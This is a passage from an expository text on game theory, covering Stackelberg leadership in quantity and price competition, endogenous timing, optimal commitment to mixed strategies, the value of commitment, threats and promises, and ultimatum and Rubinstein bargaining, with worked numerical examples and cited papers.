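So far the leader has earned more than the follower, but this depends on what the firms choose. Suppose two firms sell similar products and each sets a price. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *p*′ sells 12 − 2*p* + *p*′ units, and neither firm has any costs. Its profit is *p* × (12 − 2*p* + *p*′), which peaks at

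*p* = (12 + *p*′) / 4

If they choose at once, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

If one firm leads, it can work out the follower's price from this formula. The leader's profit is then *p* × (15 − 1.75*p*), so it charges about 4.29. The follower charges about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2, so both gain from the leader's commitment and the follower gains more.

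*Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) explains this for identical firms. If the follower matched the leader's price of 4.29, each would earn about 33.1. The follower instead undercuts slightly, which raises its own profit a little and takes customers from the leader. The leader still earns more than if both had set prices simultaneously, because it could have committed to a price of 4 and earned 32. Here too, the leader must be bound to its price, since after seeing the follower's price it would want to cut its own to about 4.02.

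Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced terms for this difference in 1985. Two players' choices are strategic substitutes if a higher choice by one makes the other want to choose lower, as with the outputs above, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to choose higher, as with the prices. In the same year, Esther Gal-Or published a rule that, of two identical players, the first mover earns more if best responses slope downwards and the second mover earns more if they slope upwards.

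In both markets, the leader wants to change what the follower does. An output leader wants its rival to produce less, and can achieve this only by producing more itself, which hurts the rival. If the firms compete on price instead, the leader charges more so that its rival will too, and the leader's higher price helps the rival.

Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, also consider whether one player's higher choice helps or harms the other, including outside ordinary markets. If two people contribute to something that benefits both, each gives less when the other gives more, so the leader gives little and the follower makes up part of the difference. This leader may find it harder to commit than a firm does, because it has to rule out giving more later, whereas a firm can't unmake goods it has already produced. Military spending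 by two hostile countries works more like prices. Each country spends more when the other does, so a leader would commit to spending less so that the other cuts back.

Gal-Or's rule can fail if the players differ enough. Amir and Stepanova (2006) show in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* that a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by leading than by following, even in price competition.

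Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that, under fairly general conditions, a follower identical to the leader earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose simultaneously. The two examples above cover both outcomes. An earlier version of the paper (von Stengel, 2003) infers that it is hard to predict who will lead, because both players want the same position.

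### Who leads when both firms can

Von Stackelberg recognised this difficulty. According to van Damme and Hurkens, he thought a stable equilibrium would result only if each firm preferred the role it had. Since both often want the same role, he concluded that theory could not in general predict which firm would get it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, describe each firm's choice between committing early, which forces the other to respond to it, and waiting, which ensures that it can respond well to the other. Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky modeled this choice as two different games in 1990.

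In one of them, the firms first announce whether they will produce early or late. The announcements bind them, and each learns the other's before choosing an output. With the outputs and profits from above, the game looks like this:

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Each firm does better by producing early, whatever the other does, so both produce early and neither leads. If the firms set prices instead, each earns 32 when they move in the same period. When one moves first, the leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2. Either order is therefore an equilibrium, though each firm would rather follow.

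These predictions depend on conditions that some contests don't meet. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, shows that each player's payoff must always rise, or always fall, as the other's choice increases, in addition to each player's best response sloping in a single direction. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi extend the analysis to best responses that change direction. Suppose two rivals spend effort to win a prize, and one, the favourite, is more likely to win. Near the equilibrium, the favourite responds to more effort with more effort, while the underdog responds with less. In the model, the underdog then moves first and commits to a lower effort, the favourite responds with less effort, and both are better off.

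In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, a firm that moves early has to choose its output without knowing whether the other is also moving early. A firm that waits sees any output the other has already chosen. If the only options are to commit to 6 or to wait, the profits are:

| | Firm 2 commits to 6 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits to 6** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

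This is another game of Chicken. If both firms try to lead, they make 12 units between them and their profit margin falls to zero, an outcome economists call Stackelberg warfare. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, each with one firm leading and the other waiting. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm commits to leading with probability 2/11 and expects to earn about 14.7, less than the 16 each would earn if neither could commit.

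A difference in costs may settle who leads. Van Damme and Hurkens use a criterion called risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is less risky for players who are unsure which one to expect. When each player has two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what it would lose by departing from that equilibrium alone.

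Suppose again that *a*₁ is 11 and *a*₂ is 12, so firm 2 has lower costs. If each firm commits to the output it would choose as leader, firm 1 loses 2.5 while firm 2 still earns 3.25. Firm 2 also gains more by leading than firm 1 does. The product of the firms' losses from deviating alone is about 17.8 for the equilibrium in which firm 2 leads and 12.5 for the one in which firm 1 leads, so the criterion selects firm 2 as leader. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the result still holds when the firms can commit to any output.

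In a numerical example, von Stackelberg had also expected the firm with lower unit costs to lead, but for a different reason. If both firms tried to lead, the older firm would lose 593.75 and the modern one 487.50, so he thought the modern firm would outlast the other. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that these losses include unavoidable fixed costs. If the modern firm's fixed costs were high enough, the same argument would make the older firm the leader, even though fixed costs don't change what either firm gains by fighting.

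Their prediction also changes with the number of periods. With three periods instead of two, the low-cost firm can safely wait, because it will lead in the remaining two if neither firm commits in the first. The high-cost firm foresees this and commits immediately. With four periods, the low-cost firm leads again, and the prediction keeps alternating as more periods are added. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with three or more separate periods is the wrong way to represent commitment. Laboratory subjects don't follow the predictions closely either. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that many delayed when the theory predicted they would produce early, and *To commit or not to commit* found that Stackelberg outcomes were extremely rare in the other game.

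When the firms compete on price, risk dominance again makes the low-cost firm the leader, but leading is now the less attractive role. The high-cost firm gains more from following, so it is more willing to wait for the other to commit. If the difference in costs is small, the high-cost firm earns the higher profit.

A firm that commits early may also have to choose before it knows how strong demand will be. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a model in which two similar firms both wait if this uncertainty is large, because being able to adjust is worth more than the chance to lead. In a version with one large firm and many small ones, the large firm commits first. Each small firm waits and stays flexible because it is too small to affect total output by committing.

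## How large the leader's gain can be in general

The 12.5% gain in von Stackelberg's market depends on the assumptions about demand and costs. In other games, a leader may gain nothing, or her payoff may grow many times over. To compare games, we need a way to find the best commitment in any game with two players and a finite number of actions. Often the leader does best by committing to a set of probabilities over her actions.

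### Committing to probabilities

Conitzer's small game shows what probabilities can add. The leader chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at once, they end up at Up and Left with 1 each. By committing to Down, the leader gets 2.

Now suppose she commits to playing Up with probability *p*, and the follower sees *p* but not the draw. Left gives him *p* and Right gives him 1 − *p*, so he prefers Right as long as *p* is below one half. Her expected payoff when he plays Right is

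3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

so she wants *p* to be as high as possible without driving him to Left.

| Probability of Up | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the leader commits to Down alone, the follower prefers Right by one unit, which is more than she needs to make him choose it. Moving probability to Up reduces that margin but gives her a chance at 3. The margin reaches zero at an even mixture, where she gets 2.5 and he gets 0.5. His payoff is then half of what he had without a leader and equal to his security level.

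The leader has to keep the draw hidden until the follower has chosen. If she tossed a coin in front of him and committed to the result, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. She would average only 1.5, and he would get 1 every time.

At the even mixture, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, but the leader gets 2.5 if he plays Right and 0.5 if he plays Left. Game theorists usually assume that he breaks ties in her favour, and they call her best commitment under that assumption, together with his response, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, he breaks ties against her.

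The leader can do almost as well even if the follower doesn't break ties in her favour. If she plays Up with probability 0.49, he strictly prefers Right, and she gets 2.49. By moving the probability closer to one half, she can get as close to 2.5 as she likes. But if he breaks ties against her, she has no best commitment, because for every probability below one half there is a slightly better one. Theorists assume favourable tie-breaking mainly to avoid this problem.

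### One linear program for each reply

In a game with many actions, the leader has infinitely many mixtures to consider. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, gives a method for finding the best one. For each possible reply, the method finds the leader's best mixture among those that would make the follower choose that reply, and then it picks the best of these mixtures. The follower never needs to randomise, since he faces fixed probabilities and some single action is always among his best replies, so the method has only a finite list of replies to try.

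Let *pᵢ* be the probability of the leader's action *i*. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) and *F*(*i*, *j*) be the leader's and the follower's payoffs when she plays *i* and he plays *j*. The method has three steps:

1. Pick one of the follower's actions, *j*.
2. Find the probabilities that maximise Σ *pᵢL*(*i*, *j*), subject to Σ *pᵢF*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σ *pᵢF*(*i*, *k*) for each of his other actions *k*. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1.
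3. Repeat this for every *j*, and take the solution that gives the leader the most.

The second step is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly. If no mixture makes *j* a best reply, the program has no solution and the leader rules out *j*.

Conitzer's game has two programs. For Left, the leader maximises *p* subject to *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1 and a payoff of 1. For Right, she maximises 2 + *p* subject to 1 − *p* ≥ *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2 and a higher payoff of 2.5, so she chooses the solution for Right.

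In the standard version of the Traveler's Dilemma, claims are whole numbers from 2 to 100, and the bonus and the penalty are both 2. Without commitment, both players claim 2. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) finds that the leader should claim 100, 99 or 97, each with probability one third. The follower then does best by claiming 99, and each player's expected payoff is 98⅓. If the leader committed to 100 alone, the follower would still claim 99, but she would get 97. The mixture leaves him worse off than that commitment would, but he still has nothing to gain by undercutting her further.

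The best commitment is easier to compute than the simultaneous-game equilibrium that is best for one player. Finding that equilibrium is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

### Why a leader who can randomise does not lose by leading

A leader who must commit to a single action can do worse than if both players moved at once, as in rock-paper-scissors or the simpler game of matching pennies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When they move at once, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability, and each expects 0. If she has to show her coin first, he shows the other side and she loses 1. If she can commit to probabilities instead, she picks one half for each side and again expects 0.

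*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) generalises this. Its main theorem is that, in a two-player game, the payoffs a leader can get by committing to a mixed strategy are, as a set, at least as high as her equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

If the leader commits to her strategy from any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, every action the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response. Her equilibrium payoff was an average of her payoffs from those actions, so at least one of them gives her that average or more. If he picks that one, she does at least as well as in the equilibrium. If he is indifferent and might pick another, she can usually shift her probabilities slightly so that he strictly prefers it.

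Another game from Leonardos and Melolidakis makes the gain visible.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and each gets 2.5. If the leader commits to the same even mixture, the follower still gets 2.5 from either action, but she gets 3.5 when he plays Left. He could not simply play Left in the simultaneous game, because she would have switched to Up and cut his payoff to 1. Her commitment prevents that switch, so she can gain 1 while her mixture and his payoff stay the same.

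The shift that breaks a tie is not always possible. Consider another of their examples.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

The equilibrium is Up and Right, with 2 each. If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 whatever he does, and if he then chooses Left, she gets 3. But any probability of Up makes him strictly prefer Right, so she cannot break the tie in favour of Left. She can be sure of 2 and may get 3, depending on how he treats a tie. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that, in general, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval whose lower end is at least her lowest equilibrium payoff and whose upper end is at least her highest.

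Such intervals depend on exact coincidences in the follower's payoffs, like the two zeros in the bottom row. In almost all games, the interval shrinks to one number. That number is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any equilibrium, including any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and both find it best to obey. The theorem covers one leader and one follower. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

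Extra options are also harmless to a leader, since she can commit to playing them with probability zero, but they can hurt a player who cannot commit. In Conitzer's game, the row player without commitment gets 1 when Up is available and would get 2 if it were removed. Schelling's bargainers gain by giving up options for the same reason.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, committing to probabilities cannot help either. The follower's best response to any mixture is the action that is worst for the leader, so she picks the mixture with the best worst case. This gives her the security level she already had, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 is also her equilibrium payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis extend the result to games where a change of strategy that raises a player's own payoff never raises the other's, and one that leaves the player's own payoff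 unchanged also leaves the other's unchanged. A leader can gain only where the two players' interests overlap to some extent.

### How easily the best commitment goes wrong

Von Stengel and Zamir's result reassures a leader about how much she can get, but it doesn't mean that she should commit to exactly the mixture the linear programs produce. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a best commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would give the leader less. They prove that in almost all games the best commitment is unique, and that it is stable exactly when it is a single action rather than a mixture.

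In the linear programs, as long as the follower strictly prefers his reply, the leader can shift a little probability from one action to another without changing what he does. Her payoff rises steadily in one direction, so she keeps shifting until she plays a single action or he is about to switch. A best mixture therefore makes him indifferent between replies, and in almost all games his other reply gives her a lower payoff. Zero-sum games are an exception. In matching pennies, the best commitment is a mixture, but the leader's expected payoff is 0 whichever reply he chooses.

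In Conitzer's game the drop is from 2.5 to 0.5. Bulinski and colleagues also show that such drops are rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, her best commitment is unlikely to be a mixture with only a small drop, and the probability of this is inversely proportional to the range's width.

She can buy protection by stopping short of the edge. Suppose the follower might choose Left unless Right is better for him by at least *m*. She then needs 1 − *p* to exceed *p* by *m*, so she sets *p* at (1 − *m*)/2 and gets

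2.5 − *m*/2

A margin of 0.2 lowers her payoff by only 0.1. The same margin helps if he slightly misreads her probabilities or if she has slightly misjudged his payoffs. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, in which the leader assumes the follower will pick, from the replies that are nearly best for him, the one that is worst for her. This matters in practice because, as they note, airports, air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used software based on Stackelberg models to schedule patrols, which have to be random to be useful.

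Bulinski and colleagues give a counterexample showing that, when the leader commits to a mixture of actions, an easily satisfied follower is not always better for the leader than one who always wants the highest expected payoff. An earlier paper on "satisfaction games" had conjectured that the easily satisfied follower is better, and had proved it for leaders who commit to single actions. The game below fits that counterexample.

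| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Against a best-responder, the leader plays Up and Down with equal probability. The follower then expects 1 from either action and, if he breaks the tie in her favour, plays Right, which gives her 2.5 on average. Now suppose the follower cares only about getting at least 1. Left guarantees this, but Right gives him less whenever she plays Up, so he chooses Left if there is any chance she will play Up. The most she can get is 2, which requires her to commit to Down and him to break the tie in her favour. She does better against the best-responder because he will risk getting nothing for a chance at a payoff of 2.

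### The value of commitment

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures the leader's gain by the ratio used above for von Stackelberg's firms. In Conitzer's game, this ratio is 2 for committing to a single action and 2.5 for committing to a mixture.

They then look for the largest value in different classes of games, and find no limit even when each player has only two actions. Their example resembles Conitzer's game. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

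| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Up is always slightly better for the leader, so without commitment the follower plays Left and she gets 0.01. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much. Moving 0.01 towards 0 and 0.99 towards 1 makes the ratio as large as one likes. The game has only one equilibrium, which the players can find by discarding actions that are never worth playing, so the large ratio does not depend on choosing an unusually bad equilibrium for comparison.

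The advantage of mixtures over single actions has no limit either. If the 0.99 is changed to 0.02, committing to Down only doubles the leader's payoff, from 0.01 to 0.02. An even mixture still makes Right a best response and gives her 0.51.

In some classes of games, the leader's gain from commitment is limited. Letchford and colleagues study networks in which each of *n* players sends one unit of traffic to a destination, and the cost of using a road is proportional to the number of players on it. The value of commitment here is the leader's cost without commitment divided by her cost with it, and the largest possible ratio is *n*.

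Commitment can reduce the leader's cost by at most a factor of *n*. Let *C* be the leader's cost on her best route if she had the network to herself. No commitment can reduce her cost below *C*. In equilibrium her cost is at most *nC*, because she could always take that route, and at worst all the other players would be on every road of it.

A two-player example shows how the leader can get close to the limit. The last road to the destination costs 1 for a lone user and 2 each if both use it. A short link elsewhere costs 0.1 for a lone user and 0.2 each if both use it. The leader can reach the last road directly at a cost of 0.1, or take a detour that costs 0.1 plus the cost of the short link. The follower can reach the short link at a cost of 2, cross it and then use the last road, or he can take a separate route to the destination that costs 4.15.

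| | Leader's route | Follower's route | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | Direct | Shared road | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| With commitment | Detour | Separate road | 1.2 | 4.15 |

When the leader commits to the detour, she raises the follower's cost of using the short link by 0.1. The shared road would now cost him 4.2, so he takes the separate one. The detour adds a little to her cost, but she has the last road to herself. Overall, her cost falls by 0.9 and his rises by 0.05. As the small costs shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches 2. If the cost of a road grows with the square of the number of users, the limit becomes *n*², and if it can grow in any way, the ratio has no limit even for two players.

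A ratio is a natural measure for costs because zero cost has a clear meaning, which a payoff of zero generally lacks. Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs changes the ratio without changing how she should play. In Conitzer's game, adding 10 to each of the leader's payoffs lowers the value of mixed commitment from 2.5 to about 1.14, while subtracting 0.9 from each original payoff raises it to 16. Letchford and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative, which excludes cases where the ratio makes no sense. In matching pennies, it would be zero divided by zero. In Anna and Ben's game of Chicken, committing raises Anna's payoff from −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium to 1, which would give a ratio of −10.

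Anna's gain from committing in Chicken also depends on which equilibrium we compare it with. She gains 2 relative to the equilibrium in which Ben goes straight, but nothing relative to the one in which he swerves.

The share of the possible improvement that the leader obtains is a measure without the first defect. It is her gain from commitment divided by the difference between her equilibrium payoff and the highest payoff she could get from any combination of actions. Adding a constant or changing the units does not affect it. The share is 75% in Conitzer's game and about 97% in the Traveler's Dilemma. In von Stackelberg's market it is only 10%, since the leader goes from 16 to 18 and a monopolist would earn 36. In the game with the ratio of 99, the share from committing to Down is also about 99%. The huge ratios found by Letchford and colleagues are therefore not only an effect of dividing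 by a small number, since commitment can take a leader from almost the worst outcome to almost the best.

We can learn little about ordinary games from extreme ones, so Letchford and colleagues also averaged over games with randomly drawn payoffs. In the smallest games, each player has two actions. If all eight payoffs are drawn independently from the same uniform range, we can work out by hand how often commitment helps.

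| Type of game | Share of games | Effect of the best mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The follower has an action that is always better | 1/2 | No gain |
| Only the leader has such an action | 1/4 | A gain in about 30% of cases |
| Two equilibria without randomness, as in Chicken | 1/8 | The leader gets the one she prefers |
| Only a mixed equilibrium | 1/8 | Always a gain |

The leader beats her best equilibrium payoff in about one game in five. In half of all games she gains nothing by committing to an action or a mixed strategy, because the follower will do the same thing regardless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, she could change his choice only by committing to how she will respond to it.

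The same calculation shows what a leader loses if she cannot randomise. If she must commit to a single action, she gets more than her best equilibrium payoff in one game in twelve and less in another one in twelve.

### What happens to the follower

The follower lost half his payoff in Conitzer's game, kept the same payoff in the game where both players had randomised evenly, and gained enormously in the Traveler's Dilemma. Leonardos and Melolidakis work out when each happens in games with two actions per player and no exact ties in the payoffs.

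If the leader's best commitment is a strategy she might have played in an equilibrium anyway, the follower gets the same payoff as in that equilibrium. In Chicken, when Anna commits to going straight, Ben gets −1, as he does in the equilibrium where she goes straight.

Otherwise, the leader must be using an action she would never play without commitment, such as Down in Conitzer's game. The simultaneous game then has only one equilibrium, and the follower loses if his payoff there was above his security level. If it was already at that level, as in the game below, he can't lose.

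| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Down** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Down is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment he plays Right and both get 0, which is his security level. If she commits to an even mixture, he gets 0.5 from either action. With the tie broken in her favour, he plays Left and she gets 2.5. Her commitment therefore raises his payoff from 0 to 0.5, whereas in Conitzer's game the leader also makes him indifferent but lowers his payoff from 1 to 0.5.

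Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in a game with finitely many actions and no exact ties, if a single action is the leader's best commitment even with mixtures allowed, then that action and the follower's reply form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. So if the leader can do better than in every equilibrium, her best commitment is a mixture. A single action may also beat every equilibrium, as Down does in Conitzer's game, but some mixture then does better still. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, however, the leader's best commitment is a single, certain output, and it earns more than the equilibrium profit. This is possible because output varies continuously, so even the smallest change moves the follower's response. In a finite game, the follower keeps to the same action until the leader's mixture has changed enough to make him switch.

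Leonardos and Melolidakis left open the corresponding rule for the follower in games with more actions. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer can change within a single game. In this game, two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and each wins a share of a battlefield's value equal to their share of the spending there. In the paper's example, the first battlefield is worth 1 to both players, and the second is worth 5 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. The follower's budget is 1.

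| Leader's budget | Leader's payoff, choosing at once | Leader's payoff, moving first | Follower's payoff, choosing at once | Follower's payoff, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.161 | 2.458 | 1.223 | 1.079 |
| 2 | 4.889 | 4.915 | 0.611 | 0.657 |

With the small budget, the leader gains about 14% and the follower loses about 12%. The leader raises her spending on the first battlefield from 0.025 to 0.136, although she cares much more about the second. The follower responds by moving money there to defend it, which leaves the second battlefield less contested. With the large budget, the leader spends less on the first battlefield than she would in equilibrium. The follower wins more of the battlefield he cares about, and both gain, though she gains only about 0.5%.

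A rich leader has little to gain from leading in this contest because she already does well without it. However the follower divides his budget, she could divide hers in the same proportions. She would then win a share of every battlefield equal to her share of the combined budget, so her equilibrium payoff is at least that share of the total value. The value of commitment therefore cannot exceed the combined budget divided by her own. This limit is 1.5 if she has twice the follower's budget and 1.1 if she has ten times as much. The limit is high for a very poor leader, and Liu and colleagues show that the actual gain can also grow without bound.

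At one budget between the two in the table, the leader's best commitment is the division she would have chosen in equilibrium. With that budget, moving first changes neither player's payoff.

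## Threats and final offers: committing to a rule of response

So far the leader has committed to an action or to a set of probabilities. With some followers she can do better by committing to a response rule, which fixes in advance how she will answer each of his possible actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she can't keep the second suspect silent by committing to an action, because he does better by confessing whatever she does. Suppose instead he has to choose first, and she has bound herself to stay silent if he stays silent and to confess if he confesses. He now gets 3 for silence and 2 for confessing, so he stays silent, and she gets 3 instead of 2.

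A leader who makes a threat commits first but acts last. Schelling describes a threat as a commitment to a strategy for the second move. A threat therefore works only if the follower acts, or at least promises what he will do, before the leader acts.

### Warnings, threats and promises

A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving what Schelling calls a warning, because she would call them anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, she is making a threat, which Schelling defines as an act one "would have no incentive to perform" but that is meant to deter. Unlike a warning, which only has to convey true information, a threat needs a commitment behind it, because she gains nothing by carrying it out once the trespasser has ignored it.

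A promise binds the leader to do something the follower wants after he has done his part. She needs one whenever he must act first and she would then have a reason to cheat. Schelling points out that companies can borrow money and sign contracts because they have a legal "right" to be sued. A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may be desperate to promise not to inform on him, but neither has a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

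Threats and promises also differ in who can cancel them. The follower must not be able to release the leader from a threat, because he would do so at once. A promise is a commitment to the follower, so he can safely hold the power to enforce it or to release the leader from it.

Some leaders need both, as in this game adapted from one of Schelling's. The leader chooses the row after seeing the follower's column, and her payoff is listed first.

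| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Down** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Left is better for the follower against either row, so the leader cannot change his choice by committing to a row or a mixture of rows. The next table shows what happens if she instead commits to a response to each of his choices.

| Leader's commitment | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Result |
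|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 2, 5 |
| Threat: Down if he plays Left | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| Promise: Up if he plays Right | 5 | 4 | 2, 5 |
| Threat and promise | 1 | 4 | 4, 4 |

The threat alone makes her worse off than no commitment. He knows that she would answer Right with Down, because Down gives her 5 instead of 4, so he plays Left and accepts the punishment. For the same reason, a government that wants spies to give themselves up has to offer them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them down.

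### What a threat costs

When the combined commitment succeeds, the leader never has to play Down against Left, but she does have to answer Right with Up, which lowers her payoff by one unit. Unlike a threat, which has to be carried out only when it fails, a promise has to be kept when it works. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises in the form of payments. In one of their games, the leader can get a positive payoff only by combining a mixed strategy with a promise to pay the follower 1 if a certain outcome occurs. That outcome occurs two thirds of the time, so she pays two thirds of a unit on average and is left with one third.

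A successful threat never has to be carried out, so a leader can threaten something that would hurt the leader more than the follower. The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had assumed that a plausible threat must hurt the other side more. Schelling disagreed, noting that the driver of a new car can threaten to smash an old one. He also argued that no threat is too large if the other side believes it. A believed threat of prison for overtime parking would deter drivers, and nobody would have to be imprisoned. But drivers might find the penalty too extreme to believe and ignore it.

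A forfeit that backs a threat, as in the house bet, must be larger than what the leader would gain by backing down. In the game above, answering Left with Down instead of Up leaves her 1 worse off, so any forfeit over 1 is enough. If carrying out a threat would leave her 100 worse off, the forfeit must be more than 100.

### How much a response rule can get

Like any other commitment, a response rule cannot push the follower below his security level, but the leader can get as close to that limit as she likes. Take any outcome that gives the follower slightly more than his security level. The leader commits to doing her part if he does his, and to the response that hurts him most if he does anything else. By refusing he could get his security level at best, so he does his part. The most she can get, or at least approach, is therefore

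max *L*(*x*) over all feasible outcomes *x* with *F*(*x*) ≥ the follower's security level

where *L* and *F* are the leader's and follower's payoffs. The feasible outcomes include averages, which the players can produce by randomising or, in a repeated game, by taking turns.

In the game above, the follower can guarantee himself 1, his security level, by playing Left. The threat and promise in the table gave him 4, more than the leader needed to offer. She could instead promise to answer Right with Up just over a quarter of the time and with Down otherwise. At exactly a quarter, his expected payoff from playing Right would be 1 and hers would be 4.75.

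A leader also gains from seeing the follower's action before she responds. In matching pennies, the follower can guarantee himself 0 on average by tossing his coin, but only if the leader can't see how it lands. If she can, she matches it every time and he loses 1. His security level against such a leader is the best he can guarantee with a single, visible action.

### Flooding the market

In von Stackelberg's market, where the margin is 12 minus total output, the leader earned 18 from its best fixed output. If it had made 12 to drive the follower out, the leader would have earned nothing.

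A response rule removes this conflict. Suppose the leader can see the rival's output and then adjust its own, and it commits to making 6 units if the rival makes none and 12 if the rival makes any. If the rival makes *q* units, the margin falls to −*q* and the rival loses *q*². The rival does better to stay out and earn zero, its security level. The leader then makes 6 units at a margin of 6 and earns 36, twice what it could earn with a fixed output. No rule could earn the leader more, because 36 is a monopolist's profit.

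If the rival makes 4 units despite the threat, a leader that floods the market loses 4 on each of the 12 units it sells, or 48 in total. It could earn 16 by making 4 units instead, so it would carry out the threat only if backing down meant forfeiting more than 64.

The leader could deter the rival just as well with a smaller flood, by committing to make just enough to push the margin slightly below zero. If the rival makes 4 units, that takes a little over 8. The rival still loses money, but the leader roughly breaks even, and a forfeit of slightly more than 16 is enough to make the threat credible. A forfeit of about 36 would cover every output the rival might choose.

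The smaller flood is also safer if the rival might make a mistake. Schelling says a threatener must allow for this even when the commitment is firm. Suppose the rival makes 4 units by mistake with probability *e*. With the full flood, the leader expects 36 − 84*e*, which is better than a guaranteed 18 only if *e* is below about 21%. With the smaller flood, it expects about 36 − 36*e*, which is better than 18 if *e* is below about 50%.

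### The final offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because it is better than nothing, but has no reason to accept zero rather than reject it. If offers must be in whole dollars, the proposer therefore offers $1 and keeps $9. Arbital's online essay *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives this as the standard solution but criticizes the analysis behind it.

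The same bound applies here, since the responder's security level is zero and $1 is the smallest amount above it. The proposer's offer also contains a threat not to negotiate further. Both players would gain by negotiating again after a rejection, so the proposer's power depends on being unable to do so. The rules of the game prevent further negotiation, whereas the buyer in Schelling's house sale had to commit himself with a bet.

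The game has other Nash equilibria. If the responder plans to reject anything below $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out that plan when offered $4, so subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out. Real people, however, often reject low offers.

Theories of bargaining without commitment give a very different answer. Nash's 1950 solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Here that is an even split, which gives 5 × 5 = 25, while the ultimatum division gives 9 × 1 = 9.

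The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached almost the same division in 1982 by modelling the offers themselves. Two bargainers take turns to propose, and each rejection delays the deal by one round. A dollar received one round later is worth only δ dollars now. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and can keep *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The current proposer must therefore offer δ*x*, so

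1 − *x* = δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1 / (1 + δ)

| Value now of a dollar one round later | Proposer's share of $10 |
|---|---|
| $0 | $10.00 |
| $0.50 | $6.67 |
| $0.90 | $5.26 |
| $0.99 | $5.03 |

Patient bargainers split the money almost equally. In the top row, a rejection destroys everything, so a counteroffer is worthless and the game is the ultimatum game with perfectly divisible money. A proposer who can make a truly final offer gains about $4 compared with patient bargaining.

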